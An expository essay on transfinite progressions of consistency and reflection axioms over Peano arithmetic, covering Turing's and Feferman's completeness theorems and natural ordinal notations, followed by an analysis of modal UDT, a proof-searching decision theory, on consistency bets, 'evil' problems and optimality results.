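A designer who trusts PA enough to add Con(PA), which gives PA+1, has the same reason to add Con(PA+1). PA+1 does not prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA+1 ignores a switch that works if and only if PA+1 is consistent. Adding Con(PA+1) gives PA+2, which does not prove its own consistency either. Combining all the theories PA+n gives a theory that proves, for each n, that PA+n is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem it still does not prove its own consistency. Extending the sequence further requires indexing the theories by infinite ordinals.

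### Ordinals and their notations

An ordinal is the shape of a well-ordering, which is an ordering in which no sequence descends forever. The natural numbers in their usual order have the shape ω. Moving 0 to the end, so that the order runs 1, 2, 3, …, 0, gives ω + 1, an infinite list followed by one more element. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives ω + ω, or ω·2. Pairs of natural numbers, compared by their first entries and then by their second, have the shape ω², which is ω copies of ω laid end to end. The ordinal ε₀ is far larger than all of these, and is the limit of the towers of ω used to measure the Goodstein sequences.

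Every ordinal other than 0 is either a successor, such as ω + 1, which comes directly after another ordinal, or a limit, such as ω, ω² or ε₀, which does not.

PA's formulas are about numbers, so we can represent an ordinal in PA only through an ordinal notation, a computable ordering of numbers that stands for the ordinal. The usual notation for ε₀ uses expressions such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 5, with exponents written in the same way. Each expression has a code number, and a program can find the larger of two expressions by comparing them term by term.

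Stephen Kleene devised a more general system in which a single number names an ordinal. In one version, 0 names 0, and if a names α, then 2^a names α + 1. So 1, 2, 4 and 16 name the ordinals 1, 2, 3 and 4. If e is the code of a program that outputs names of larger and larger ordinals, then 3·5^e names their limit. Each finite ordinal has exactly one name, but ω has infinitely many, because many different programs list finite ordinals. To know that 3·5^e is a name, one has to know what program e does on every input. No formula of arithmetic defines the set of names.

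### Defining the ladder

With PA as the base theory, the consistency ladder has three clauses:

- T₀ is PA.
- T_{α+1} is T_α plus Con(T_α).
- T_λ, for a limit λ, is the union of all T_α with α below λ.

The reflection ladder has the same clauses, with uniform reflection for T_α in place of Con(T_α). On the consistency ladder, the finite stage T_n is PA+n. T_ω proves every true sentence built from □ and ⊥, because each has a proof in some PA+n. Con(T_ω) is not such a sentence, because it amounts to "for every n, PA+n is consistent", which quantifies over n.

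Walsh points out that the three clauses do not yet determine T_{ω+1}. To write Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we need a formula that picks out the axioms of T_ω. Two formulas can pick out the same axioms without PA proving that they do, and the resulting consistency statements may then differ in strength. An ordinal notation settles which formula to use. The diagonal lemma then gives a single formula for all stages, under which x is an axiom of stage α if x is an axiom of PA or the consistency statement of a stage before α. The theory at a given stage therefore depends on the notation as well as on the ordinal.

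### Turing's completeness theorem

Alan Turing introduced these progressions in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) to ask how far they could overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorem. His result for Π1 sentences appears very strong.

**Turing's completeness theorem.** For every true Π1 sentence θ there is a notation for ω + 1 along which the consistency ladder proves θ.

Let θ state that no number passes a certain test. *What Alan T. did for his PhD* (Aaronson, 2011) presents the construction as a program P that prints axioms. P first prints the axioms of PA. Then, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it tests the numbers up to n. If none passes, P prints Con(T_n). If one passes, P instead prints Con(T_P), where T_P is the theory whose axioms P itself prints. P can refer to itself in this way because Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own code, just as the diagonal lemma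 allows a sentence to refer to itself.

1. If θ is true, P prints PA's axioms and Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂), …. These are the axioms of T_ω, so P describes stage ω correctly.
2. If θ is false, P at some point prints Con(T_P). T_P then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the argument in line 2, so PA ⊢ Con(T_P) → θ.
4. Stage ω + 1 adds Con(T_P) as an axiom and therefore proves θ.

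Lines 3 and 4 do not depend on whether θ is true. If θ is false, the theory in line 4 still proves θ, because it is then inconsistent and proves everything. Suppose a switch works if and only if θ is true. An agent that reasons in this theory flips the switch in either case, so an observer learns nothing about θ from seeing it act.

The infinitely many consistency statements below stage ω contribute nothing to the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows this with a simpler construction, which describes the axioms of PA as "the usual ones, and also 0 = 1 if some number passes the test". If θ is true, no number passes the test, so this description picks out exactly PA's axioms. But the statement that the theory described this way is consistent implies θ. Turing's construction uses stage ω only because Kleene's system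 does not allow unusual descriptions at the finite stages.

To know that P yields a notation for ω, one must know that P never prints Con(T_P), which is the same as knowing θ. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". In his example, one would have to assume Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, to accept the notation. Welch adds in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* that deciding whether a number is a notation is in general harder than deciding the original Π1 question.

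Turing had also hoped to classify theorems by depth, so that a theorem is deeper if its proof requires a larger ordinal. This makes sense only if all notations for the same ordinal lead to the same theorems, a property he called invariance. His completeness theorem rules out invariance. If all notations for ω + 1 gave the same theorems, any one of them would give a theory that proves every true Π1 sentence and no false one. One could then decide whether any program halts by running it while searching the theory for a proof that it runs forever. No method can decide this, so the notations for ω + 1 cannot all give the same theorems. Turing extended the conflict between completeness and invariance to "almost any reasonable notation for ordinals".

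### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing was mainly interested in Π2 sentences, such as the statement that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. He expected his progression, which used a form of local reflection, to prove all the true ones, but he could not show this. Feferman showed in 1962 that the progression leaves some true Π2 sentences unproved.

However often one repeats local reflection, it proves only sentences that already follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences. This holds for the first step because each local reflection axiom for PA follows from PA and at most one true Π1 sentence. The same argument applies at every later successor stage, and limit stages prove only what earlier stages prove. But PA and the true Π1 sentences do not prove every true Π2 sentence, because the set of sentences they prove is definable by a Σ2 formula and the set of true Π2 sentences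 is not. Goodstein's theorem is one of the true Π2 sentences they do not prove.

With uniform reflection the outcome is very different.

By Feferman's completeness theorem, every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved by iterating reflection along some notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

Feferman's proof is notoriously intricate. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much shorter proof using ACA₀, a theory that adds sets of numbers to PA, with a set for every property that arithmetic can define. PA already proves every sentence about numbers alone that ACA₀ proves.

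The proof first turns the sentence φ into an ordering. If φ is false, some function on the numbers supplies all the witnesses needed to refute it. The finite beginnings of candidates for this function form a tree, in which a branch stops as soon as the attempted refutation fails. So φ is true exactly when every branch stops. The proof then arranges the points of the tree in a line, with each point after all its extensions, so that an infinite branch becomes an infinite descent. The result is a computable ordering L, and ACA₀ proves that φ is true if and only if L is well-ordered.

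PA cannot express "L is well-ordered", since this concerns all sets of numbers, but it can express transfinite induction along L with a list of sentences, one for each formula. ACA₀ with the axiom that L is well-ordered proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with these induction axioms. So PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.

The remaining step is to derive the induction from reflection. Let R_a be the stage of the reflection ladder at position a in L. The claim is that R_a proves transfinite induction along L up to every position b before a. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive the claim in PA from the assumption that PA proves it. Under this assumption, R_a proves "for every c before b, R_b proves induction up to c". R_a also contains uniform reflection for R_b, so it proves "for every c before b, induction up to c holds", and induction up to b follows. With one extra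 position on top of L, the ladder proves induction along all of L, and therefore φ.

Uniform reflection enters this argument where it passes from "each instance is provable" to "all instances hold", as in the proof of Goodstein's theorem.

The circularity in Turing's theorem remains. L is well-ordered exactly when φ is true, so anyone who can certify that L is well-ordered already knows that φ is true.

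Pakhomov and colleagues also determine how far along the ordinals the step must be repeated. Their bounds depend on the complexity of the sentence to be proved and on whether one uses Kleene's notations or any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear.

| True sentences | Length that suffices, any such ordering | Length that suffices, Kleene's notations |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
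| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π2n+1 | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |
| All of arithmetic | below ω^ω | below ω^ω |

Kleene's notations require going further along the ordinals because they carry extra information. For instance, a program can tell which positions are limits, and this leaves fewer ways to build the truth of a sentence into the notation.

From Π3 on, the bounds for computable orderings are sharp. For every n ≥ 1, some true Π2n sentence has no proof along any ordering of length ω^n or less. The argument resembles the one against local reflection. A Σ2n formula can express that a part of the ordering fits inside a given ordinal below ω^n. So with all true Σ2n sentences as extra axioms, the ladder along the ordinary notation for ω^n proves everything provable along unusual orderings of that length. Provability in this combined theory is Σ2n, so some true Π2n sentence is not provable in it.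 The bound ω^ω is also the best possible for arithmetic as a whole, and is far below Feferman's bound.

Pakhomov and colleagues regard the existence of any such bound as a negative result. Every truth of arithmetic is proved at some stage below ω^ω, so when arbitrary notations are allowed, the length of the shortest iteration that proves a sentence does not measure its strength.

Feferman proved that the reflection ladder can prove every true sentence of arithmetic along a single path of notations, each extending the ones before. Following such a path avoids having to choose a new notation for each sentence. But he and Clifford Spector then showed that other paths miss some true sentences, and Walsh notes that identifying a path that misses none is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

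### Natural notations and the height of a theory

In *Transfinite Progressions*, Franzén (2004) distinguishes two traditions. Turing and Feferman assigned theories to all notations and asked what one can prove by choosing among them. Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev instead fixed one well-behaved ordering in advance, such as the usual notation for ε₀, and compared what different axioms prove along it. Because the fixed ordering leaves no way to hide information in the choice of notation, a theory's position in the ordering does measure its strength.

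Schmerl's central result, from 1979, converts one kind of reflection into another. It starts from primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, the weak theory that finitists accept. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) states it as follows, for n ≥ 1 and α > 0:

**Schmerl's formula.** Repeating Πn+1 reflection α times proves the same Πn sentences as repeating Πn reflection ω^α times.

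Consistency is Π1 reflection, so the formula tells us how many steps of consistency match one step of a stronger reflection principle. One step of Π2 reflection proves the same Π1 sentences as ω steps of consistency. One step of Π3 reflection proves the same Π1 sentences as ω steps of Π2 reflection, and so as ω^ω steps of consistency. Π4 reflection matches ω^(ω^ω) steps of consistency, and each further level adds one more ω to the tower. PA is equivalent to PRA with reflection at every level, so the Π1 theorems of PA are exactly those obtained by repeating consistency over PRA along all the ordinals below ε₀.

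Beklemishev (1995), in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency*, found a similar rate for local reflection. Over sufficiently strong theories, repeating local reflection α times proves the same Π1 sentences as repeating consistency ω^α times. For α = 1, this means that PA with local reflection proves the axiom of PA+n for every n, but no Π1 sentence that doesn't follow from these axioms. An agent that cares only about Π1 sentences therefore gains exactly ω consistency steps by adopting local reflection.

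These conversions give a theory a height, called its Π1 ordinal, which is the number of consistency steps needed to reach the theory's Π1 theorems from a fixed weak theory. Walsh gives ε₀ as the height of PA and ε₀·2 as the height of PA+1. Adding the single axiom Con(PA) to PA therefore adds as many steps as it took to reach PA from the weak theory. This measure is close to the classification by depth that Turing wanted, but it requires a natural notation fixed in advance. It also works only for theories whose Π1 theorems are the same as those of some stage of the ladder. Familiar theories seem to have this property, but not all theories do.

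Gentzen's consistency proof for PA uses the same ordinal, ε₀. The proof relies on transfinite induction up to ε₀, which PA cannot prove, and otherwise only on reasoning that nearly everyone accepts as finitary. More generally, a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is, informally, the least ordinal along which induction suffices to prove the theory consistent.

This definition is hard to make precise because a formal induction axiom refers to a notation for an ordinal, not to the ordinal itself. Kreisel showed that one can prove the consistency of any reasonable theory by induction along a sufficiently strange notation for ω. Beklemishev showed that, for any such theory and any computable ordinal, there is also a notation for that ordinal along which induction does not suffice to prove the theory's consistency. A common alternative is the supremum of the well-orderings that the theory can prove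 to be well-ordered. This avoids strange notations, but it applies only to theories that can express well-ordering. It is also coarser, because adding a true sentence of arithmetic such as Con(PA) does not change it.

People who work with the usual notation for ε₀ agree that it is natural, but no one has a definition of "natural" that would confirm this. Walsh calls this the canonicity problem and finds no convincing evidence that it has a precise solution.

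### Why natural theories line up

The same difficulty arises for theories themselves. One theory has at least the consistency strength of another if a weak base theory proves that the consistency of the first implies the consistency of the second. Some pairs of theories are incomparable in this ordering, and there are infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each is weaker than the one before. But logicians have found such cases only by constructing theories for the purpose, with self-reference and similar devices. The theories that mathematicians use for other reasons, from weak fragments of arithmetic through PA to set theory with very strong axioms of infinity, all seem to fall into a single line without infinite descents.

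Jeon and Walsh (2023), in *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory*, count explaining this pattern among the central problems in the foundations of mathematics. Some extensions of set theory contradict one another but are still comparable in strength, and the stronger one proves every arithmetical sentence that the weaker one proves. An agent whose goals concern only numbers therefore has to decide only how much to assume when it chooses between two such extensions, since their arithmetical theorems do not conflict.

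Walsh's proposed explanation is that each natural theory has the same Π1 theorems as some stage of a reflection ladder along a natural notation. If so, the theories are linearly ordered because the stages are. But there are smaller steps than consistency, which raises the question of why consistency should be the step from one stage to the next. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann proposed slow consistency, which asserts the consistency of the xth fragment of PA only if a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at x. PA does not prove that this function always has a value, and PA with slow consistency lies strictly between PA and PA+1. Its inventors regard slow consistency as natural, but Walsh is not convinced.

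A theorem by Antonio Montalbán and Walsh supports the special role of consistency. It concerns computable operations that turn a sentence φ into another sentence and are monotone, meaning that a stronger input never gives a weaker output. There are theories strictly between φ and φ together with its consistency statement, but no computable monotone operation always produces one. Slow consistency is not a counterexample, because it coincides with ordinary consistency once φ implies that the fast-growing function always has a value.

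Pakhomov and Walsh proved that a related ordering has no infinite descents. Among extensions of ACA₀ whose Π¹₁ theorems are true, there is no infinite sequence in which each theory proves that the Π¹₁ theorems of the next are true. (A Π¹₁ sentence makes a claim about all sets of numbers, for example that a given ordering is well-ordered.) Every such theory therefore has a rank in the ordering, and for all but the weakest, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) acknowledges that this explains only half of the pattern, since it does not explain why any two natural theories are comparable.

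*A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (Pakhomov and Lazar, 2026) proves that consistency strength orders a smaller class of theories both linearly and without infinite descending sequences. These theories lie between ACA₀ and Bar Induction, which adds transfinite induction along all well-orderings, and each arises from ACA₀ by finitely many applications of a few reflection operations.

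Pakhomov and Lazar also give a simple argument for why the members of a family built from reflection should be comparable in strength. Suppose each theory in the family has the same Π¹₁ theorems as the base theory plus reflection for all weaker members. If some members were incomparable, one could choose a lowest such pair. The same members would be weaker than each of the two, so the two would have the same Π¹₁ theorems and be equally strong, which contradicts their being incomparable. The argument also assumes that the base theory can prove which members are equivalent. Pakhomov and Lazar could not establish this in advance for their own family, so they use a longer proof. They leave open how many of the natural theories in this range their class contains, since that depends on what counts as natural.

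### What a reasoner has to trust

Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, the skill of arranging the steps of a proof, and intuition, the ability to judge without a proof that something is correct. Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system can eliminate intuition. Turing hoped that with a sequence of theories, intuition would be needed only to judge that a given formula stands for an ordinal, and a machine could do the rest.

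This also requires trust in the starting theory. Turing considered it "most unsound" to rely on a sequence of theories built on the system from Gödel's 1931 paper, because nobody knew whether all of that system's theorems about numbers were true.

The argument that every stage is sound requires trusting both PA and the ordinal notation. If PA is sound, then stage 0 is sound. Each successor step adds true axioms to a sound theory, and each limit step only collects earlier axioms. Every stage is then sound by transfinite induction along the notation, which works only if the notation is well-ordered. If it isn't, a stage can even be inconsistent.

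For each ordinal below ε₀ in the usual notation, PA proves every instance of transfinite induction, so someone who already trusts PA needs no further assumption about the ordering. From ε₀ on, the reason to accept the induction has to come from outside PA. Most mathematicians find it obvious that the usual notation for ε₀ is well-ordered, but that judgement relies on what Turing called intuition, and such judgements get harder as the ordinals grow and their notations become more complicated.

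An agent cannot use the reflection ladder to check whether an ordering is well-ordered. The last step in the proof of Feferman's theorem works for every computable ordering that PA proves to be linear, whether or not it is well-ordered. Each stage therefore proves transfinite induction along the earlier parts of its own notation, even where that induction fails. If the designer has chosen an ordering that is not well-ordered, the agent will still find proofs that it is well-ordered.

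## Choosing the best action when only the action matters

An agent with several actions and outcomes, rather than one switch to flip or leave alone, also needs a rule for which proofs to look for first. The usual rule is modal UDT. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an earlier proposal for how an agent should reason about its own choices. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Vladimir Slepnev reformulated it in provability logic.

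### Modal UDT

Number the outcomes 1, 2, …, n from best to worst, and the actions 1, 2, …, m in any fixed order. Let Aᵢ mean "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ mean "outcome j occurs". Modal UDT works as follows:

1. Start with outcome 1. For each action i in order, search for a PA proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ, where j is the current outcome.
2. As soon as a search succeeds, take the action in that proof.
3. If the searches for all actions fail, go on to the next outcome.
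4. If all searches for all outcomes fail, take a default action, here action 1.

With two actions and two outcomes, the agent searches for proofs of A₁ → U₁, A₂ → U₁, A₁ → U₂ and A₂ → U₂, in that order.

If the agent does not take action i, then Aᵢ → Uⱼ is true for every outcome j. If PA is sound, the agent cannot act on an implication that is true only for this reason, because an agent that acts on a proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ takes action i, and so outcome j occurs.

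The agent's environment is a modal decision problem, which is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ built from □, ⊥, connectives and a variable for each action, where Pⱼ is the condition for outcome j. PA must prove that exactly one outcome occurs. A modal decision theory is a similar list that gives the condition for each action in terms of the outcomes. Modal UDT and "always take action 2" are both examples.

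In a decision theory's formulas, outcomes may appear only inside boxes. An environment can run the agent to find out what it does, but if the agent also ran the environment, neither would finish. The agent therefore has to reason about the environment through proofs. Restricting outcomes to boxes also ensures, by the theorem of de Jongh and Sambin, that the definitions of actions and outcomes together have a unique solution.

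A decision problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, with **a** and **b** standing for two agents' lists of actions, the condition is

PA ⊢ (**a** ↔ **b**) → (**P**(**a**) ↔ **P**(**b**)).

This condition formalizes the idea that an agent's reward in a fair problem depends on what it does, not on how it decides. The condition holds automatically if the action variables occur only outside boxes.

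A problem that rewards an agent if PA proves that the agent acts is not provably extensional. For example, one agent might always act, while another acts if and only if PA is consistent. Both act, but PA proves this only of the first, so only the first gets the reward. Problems of this kind involve predicting the agent and have their own difficulties.

In a provably extensional problem, we can replace any agent that takes action i with one that always takes action i. Let Oᵢⱼ be the sentence "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome j", which contains no variables. Then for every agent,

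PA ⊢ Aᵢ → (Uⱼ ↔ Oᵢⱼ).

The problem therefore amounts to a table of variable-free sentences, one for each pair of an action and an outcome. To choose well, the agent has to prove enough of the true ones.

### A bet on the consistency of PA

Suppose action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if PA is inconsistent. The formula for winning is

U₁ ↔ (A₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (A₂ ∧ □⊥),

and U₂, losing, is its negation. The actions occur only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. PA is consistent, so the agent ought to take action 1.

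We can find what modal UDT does by ranks, since a boxed sentence holds at a rank if the sentence inside holds at every lower rank. At rank 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the search for A₁ → U₁ succeeds and the agent takes action 1. But □⊥ also holds there, so action 1 loses and A₁ → U₁ is false at rank 0. From rank 1 on, the search for A₁ → U₁ therefore fails. Continuing in this way gives the following values:

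| Rank | First proof the agent finds | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₁ → U₁ | 1 | loses |
| 1 | A₂ → U₁ | 2 | loses |
| 2 | A₁ → U₂ | 1 | wins |
| 3 and up | A₂ → U₂ | 2 | loses |

The true value is the one on which the ranks settle, so the agent takes action 2 and loses.

This result may seem odd because the agent takes an action it has proved will lose. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove A₁ → U₁ and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and action 2 loses. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves A₂ → U₂. PA proves neither that action 1 wins nor that it loses, and the agent acts on the only proof it has.

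Fallenstein described the PA agent in this problem as proving nothing and taking its default action. With the search order given above, the agent finds a proof, so it never uses its default. Fallenstein's broader point still holds, since an agent that reasons in PA can lose the bet.

The order in which the agent tries actions also matters. If it tries action 2 before action 1 for each outcome, it takes action 1 and wins, but only because of this arbitrary design choice. With this order, the agent takes action 1 only if its search for a proof of A₂ → U₁ has failed. That search can fail only if PA is consistent, so PA proves A₁ → U₁.

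An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 takes action 1 with either order of actions, because PA+1 proves ¬□⊥ and therefore proves that action 1 wins and action 2 loses.

Adding a true axiom can make an agent's choice worse. Suppose the bet is changed so that action 1 wins if PA+1 is consistent and action 2 wins if it is not, which replaces □⊥ with □□⊥ in the formula for U₁. The PA+1 agent now takes action 2 and loses, making the same mistake that the PA agent made in the original bet, with every rank shifted up by one.

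The PA agent, however, wins the new bet. Its actions at ranks 0 to 3 are 1, 2, 2 and 1. From rank 4 on, all four searches fail, and it takes its default, action 1. The proof of A₂ → U₂ that led it to the wrong action in the original bet is no longer available, because at rank 1 it takes action 2 and wins. Adding Con(PA) restores that proof but doesn't let the agent prove that action 1 wins. For that it needs Con(PA+1), and with that axiom it wins because of a proof rather than by default.

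These calculations are mechanical. In 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the checking program of Barasz and colleagues to modal UDT. Their version is a few lines of Haskell and takes the n in PA+n as a setting. Its output soon contradicted a result about a prediction problem that they thought they had proved by hand. When they checked their proof, they found a mistake.

### Evil problems

For any modal decision theory with at least two actions, one can construct a provably extensional problem on which it does badly and a very simple agent does well. Such a problem is called evil, and the decision theory it targets is called the victim. An agent facing an evil problem gets the best outcome if its action differs from the one the victim would take there, and the second-best outcome otherwise.

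We can define this problem without circularity, even though it depends on what the victim does in it. The victim always takes the same action as itself, so PA can prove that when the victim faces the problem, outcome 1 never occurs and outcome 2 always does. From this we can work out the victim's action, write it as a variable-free sentence, and put that sentence into the definition. The action of the agent facing the problem occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

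Take the PA agent as the victim, with two actions and two outcomes. Since U₁ is false and U₂ is true at every rank, its actions are easy to calculate:

- At rank 0, every search succeeds, so it takes action 1.
- At rank 1, the search for A₁ → U₁ fails, because the agent takes action 1 at rank 0 and U₁ is false. The search for A₂ → U₁ succeeds, because the agent does not take action 2 at rank 0. It takes action 2.
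- From rank 2 on, both searches for the best outcome fail. The search for A₁ → U₂ succeeds because U₂ always holds, so it takes action 1.

The PA agent therefore takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best one.

The PA+1 agent also wins this problem. Its axiom ¬□⊥ holds from rank 1 on, so rank 0 does not affect its proofs. The agent takes action 1 at ranks 0, 1 and 2, and action 2 from rank 3 on. The victim takes action 1 from rank 3 on, so their actions differ and the PA+1 agent gets the best outcome.

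PA+1 does not prove that the victim takes action 1, since the victim takes action 2 at rank 1. But the PA+1 agent takes action 2 only if it fails to prove A₁ → U₁, and it can fail only if PA+1 is consistent. PA can prove that if PA+1 is consistent, then the victim takes action 1. So the agent can prove that taking action 2 will bring the best outcome.

The results for both bets and for the evil problems aimed at PA and PA+1 are as follows:

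| Problem | PA agent | PA+1 agent | PA+n agent, n ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the consistency of PA | action 2, loses | action 1, wins | action 1, wins |
| Bet on the consistency of PA+1 | action 1 by default, wins | action 2, loses | action 1, wins |
| Evil problem aimed at the PA agent | action 1, loses | action 2, wins | action 2, wins |
| Evil problem aimed at the PA+1 agent | action 1, loses | action 1, loses | action 2, wins |

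Every PA+n agent takes action 1 in the evil problem designed against it, by the same calculation with the ranks shifted up by n. An agent that always takes action 2 therefore wins all of these problems without proving anything. But that agent has its own evil problem, in which action 1 brings the best outcome. Every modal decision theory has an evil problem, so none does as well as possible on every provably extensional problem.

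The argument also works without provability logic. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version in which an agent may take one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if a given decision theory permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. If the theory permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If the theory permits the opaque box, that box is empty, and anyone who takes the transparent box does at least as well as the theory's followers.

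Skalse points out that the problem does not punish agents for following the theory, so it is not unfair in that sense. The person who fills the boxes need not know which theory the agent follows, and every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents. A better choice is available, but a follower of the theory does not make it.

Skalse considers two more promising replies. One is that the theory's followers and their rivals do not face the same problem, because they know different things. A follower who knows which theory it follows can draw conclusions about its own choice that a rival cannot draw about its own. But requiring agents to have the same knowledge would also exclude some versions of well-known problems in which a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to choose.

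The other reply is that taking the $1,000 is the right decision for the theory's followers, since they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But a rival who takes the $2,000 also seems to decide correctly. The right action would then depend on which decision theory the agent follows, and Skalse finds it unclear how to make sense of that.

Randomising helps the victim only partly. If the victim chooses at random and the environment cannot observe the result, the environment can't ensure that the victim loses, but it can still reward whichever action the victim is least likely to take. With ten actions, the victim then has at most a one in ten chance of the reward, while an agent that always takes the rewarded action is certain to get it.

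When an agent that acts on proofs fails in this way, it cannot prove which action is rewarded before it chooses, but an agent with stronger axioms often can. This suggests choosing the decision problem first, then asking whether some true axioms would let modal UDT do as well as possible on it.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that such axioms always exist, after obtaining a version for proofs of limited length with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares.

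**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a true sentence φ, built from □ and ⊥, such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

The proof puts the facts about the problem directly into the axiom. Let f(i) be the actual outcome of action i. For each action i, the sentence "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome f(i)" is true. Let φ be the conjunction of these sentences.

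1. By provable extensionality, an agent that takes action i gets the same outcome as one that always takes action i, and PA proves this. So PA plus φ proves Aᵢ → U_f(i) for every action i.
2. Let j\* be the best of the outcomes f(1), …, f(m), and let i\* be an action that leads to it. By line 1, the search for a proof that action i\* leads to outcome j\* succeeds unless the agent has already stopped.
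3. Suppose the agent stops when it finds a proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ. It then takes action i. PA is sound and φ is true, so the implication is true and the agent gets outcome j.
4. The agent searches from the best outcome down, so j is at least as good as j\*. No action leads to anything better than j\*, so the agent gets outcome j\*.

For line 2, the axioms must be strong enough to prove something about the best action. They must also be true for line 3, because otherwise the agent could stop after proving that it will get a better outcome, even though that outcome does not occur.

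The theorem gives the agent little help in finding φ, since anyone who can write φ down in this way already knows what every action leads to. It shows that modal UDT needs only the relevant facts to make the best choice, and that self-reference does not prevent it from doing so.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version that compares modal UDT with any modal decision theory, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the proof. Suppose φ is a true sentence, and PA plus φ proves which action the other theory takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome it gets. Then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as that theory.

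The proof is similar. Since the rival takes action i and gets outcome j, provable extensionality implies that any agent that takes action i gets outcome j. So PA plus φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for modal UDT, and its search stops at that proof or at one with an outcome at least as good. Soundness then ensures that the agent gets the outcome in the proof it found.

This version implies the original theorem if the rival is an agent that always takes the best action. Modal UDT then needs only an axiom that lets it prove what that action leads to, not what the other actions lead to. The same result means that the victim of an evil problem could have matched an agent that beat it if the victim's axioms had let it prove what that agent does and the outcome it gets.

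### Why consistency axioms are enough

Christiano's version still uses an axiom chosen for a particular problem and rival. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that a consistency axiom can always replace that axiom. For every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT in PA+n does as well as possible for every n ≥ n₀.

This is because the sentences Oᵢⱼ, which state what each action leads to, are built only from □ and ⊥, and every true sentence of this kind has a proof in some PA+n. There are finitely many Oᵢⱼ, so we can choose n₀ large enough for PA+n₀ to prove all the true ones. The proof of the optimality theorem then works with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ in place of φ, for any n ≥ n₀.

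When *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* first appeared, Fallenstein and Herreshoff's simplification seemed to depend on an unpublished folk theorem, but the theorem turned out to be in George Boolos's book on provability logic. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls it the normal form theorem and counts it among the oldest results in the subject. Čačić and Vuković (2012), in *A note on normal forms for the closed fragment of system IL*, state it in a form that gives the required n. The sentence holds on finitely many separate blocks of ranks, and the last block may continue forever. If the sentence is true, the last block continues forever, and PA+n proves the sentence exactly when n is at or after the start of that block.

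The victim's action in the evil problem aimed at the PA agent is an example. The victim takes action 1 at rank 0 and from rank 2 on, so the sentence that it takes action 1 is equivalent to

□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥.

The last block starts at rank 2, so PA+2 is the weakest PA+n that proves it. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a procedure that solves self-referential definitions rank by rank and gives answers in this form.

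Counting how deeply the boxes in a sentence are nested also gives a sufficient n, without calculating any ranks. A sentence without boxes has the same value at every rank. Suppose that a variable-free sentence C keeps the same value from rank d on. If C holds at every rank, so does □C. Otherwise, C first fails at some rank k no higher than d. Then □C holds only at ranks 0 to k, so it is equivalent to □ᵏ⁺¹⊥. In both cases, □C keeps the same value from rank d + 1 on. Each further layer of boxes therefore raises the rank at which the value settles by at most one, so PA+d is enough for any problem whose boxes are nested at most d deep.

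The bet on the consistency of PA has boxes nested one deep, so PA+1 is enough. The bet on PA+1 has boxes nested two deep and needs PA+2. The nesting depth gives only an upper bound on the strength needed. For example, the evil problem aimed at the PA agent has boxes nested two deep when we write the victim's action as above, but the PA+1 agent wins it.

The simplification also covers a variant of modal UDT that "plays chicken" with its environment. This variant first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if so, takes that action. This step is meant to ensure that a consistent agent never proves in advance that it will not take a given action. Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should hold for this variant too.

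### Each problem has a sufficient n, but no n suffices for all

For each provably extensional modal problem, some n is large enough, so a designer who knows which problem the agent will face can choose n to fit it. But no single n is large enough for every such problem. However large n is, the PA+n agent loses the evil problem aimed at it and the bet on the consistency of PA+n.

Raising n during the search does not remove the limit. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* studies an escalating version of modal UDT that increases n by one after each failed search. This lets it use the consistency of the theories in its earlier searches to prove that those searches failed. With two actions and two outcomes, however, it makes at most four searches, so if it starts in PA, it gets no further than PA+3. A calculation by ranks shows that it still loses the bet on the consistency of PA. It is also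 a modal decision theory, so it has its own evil problem.

A program can do better by reading the problem before choosing its theory. It finds the nesting depth d of the boxes in the problem's formulas, then runs modal UDT in PA+d. This gets the best available outcome on every provably extensional modal problem.

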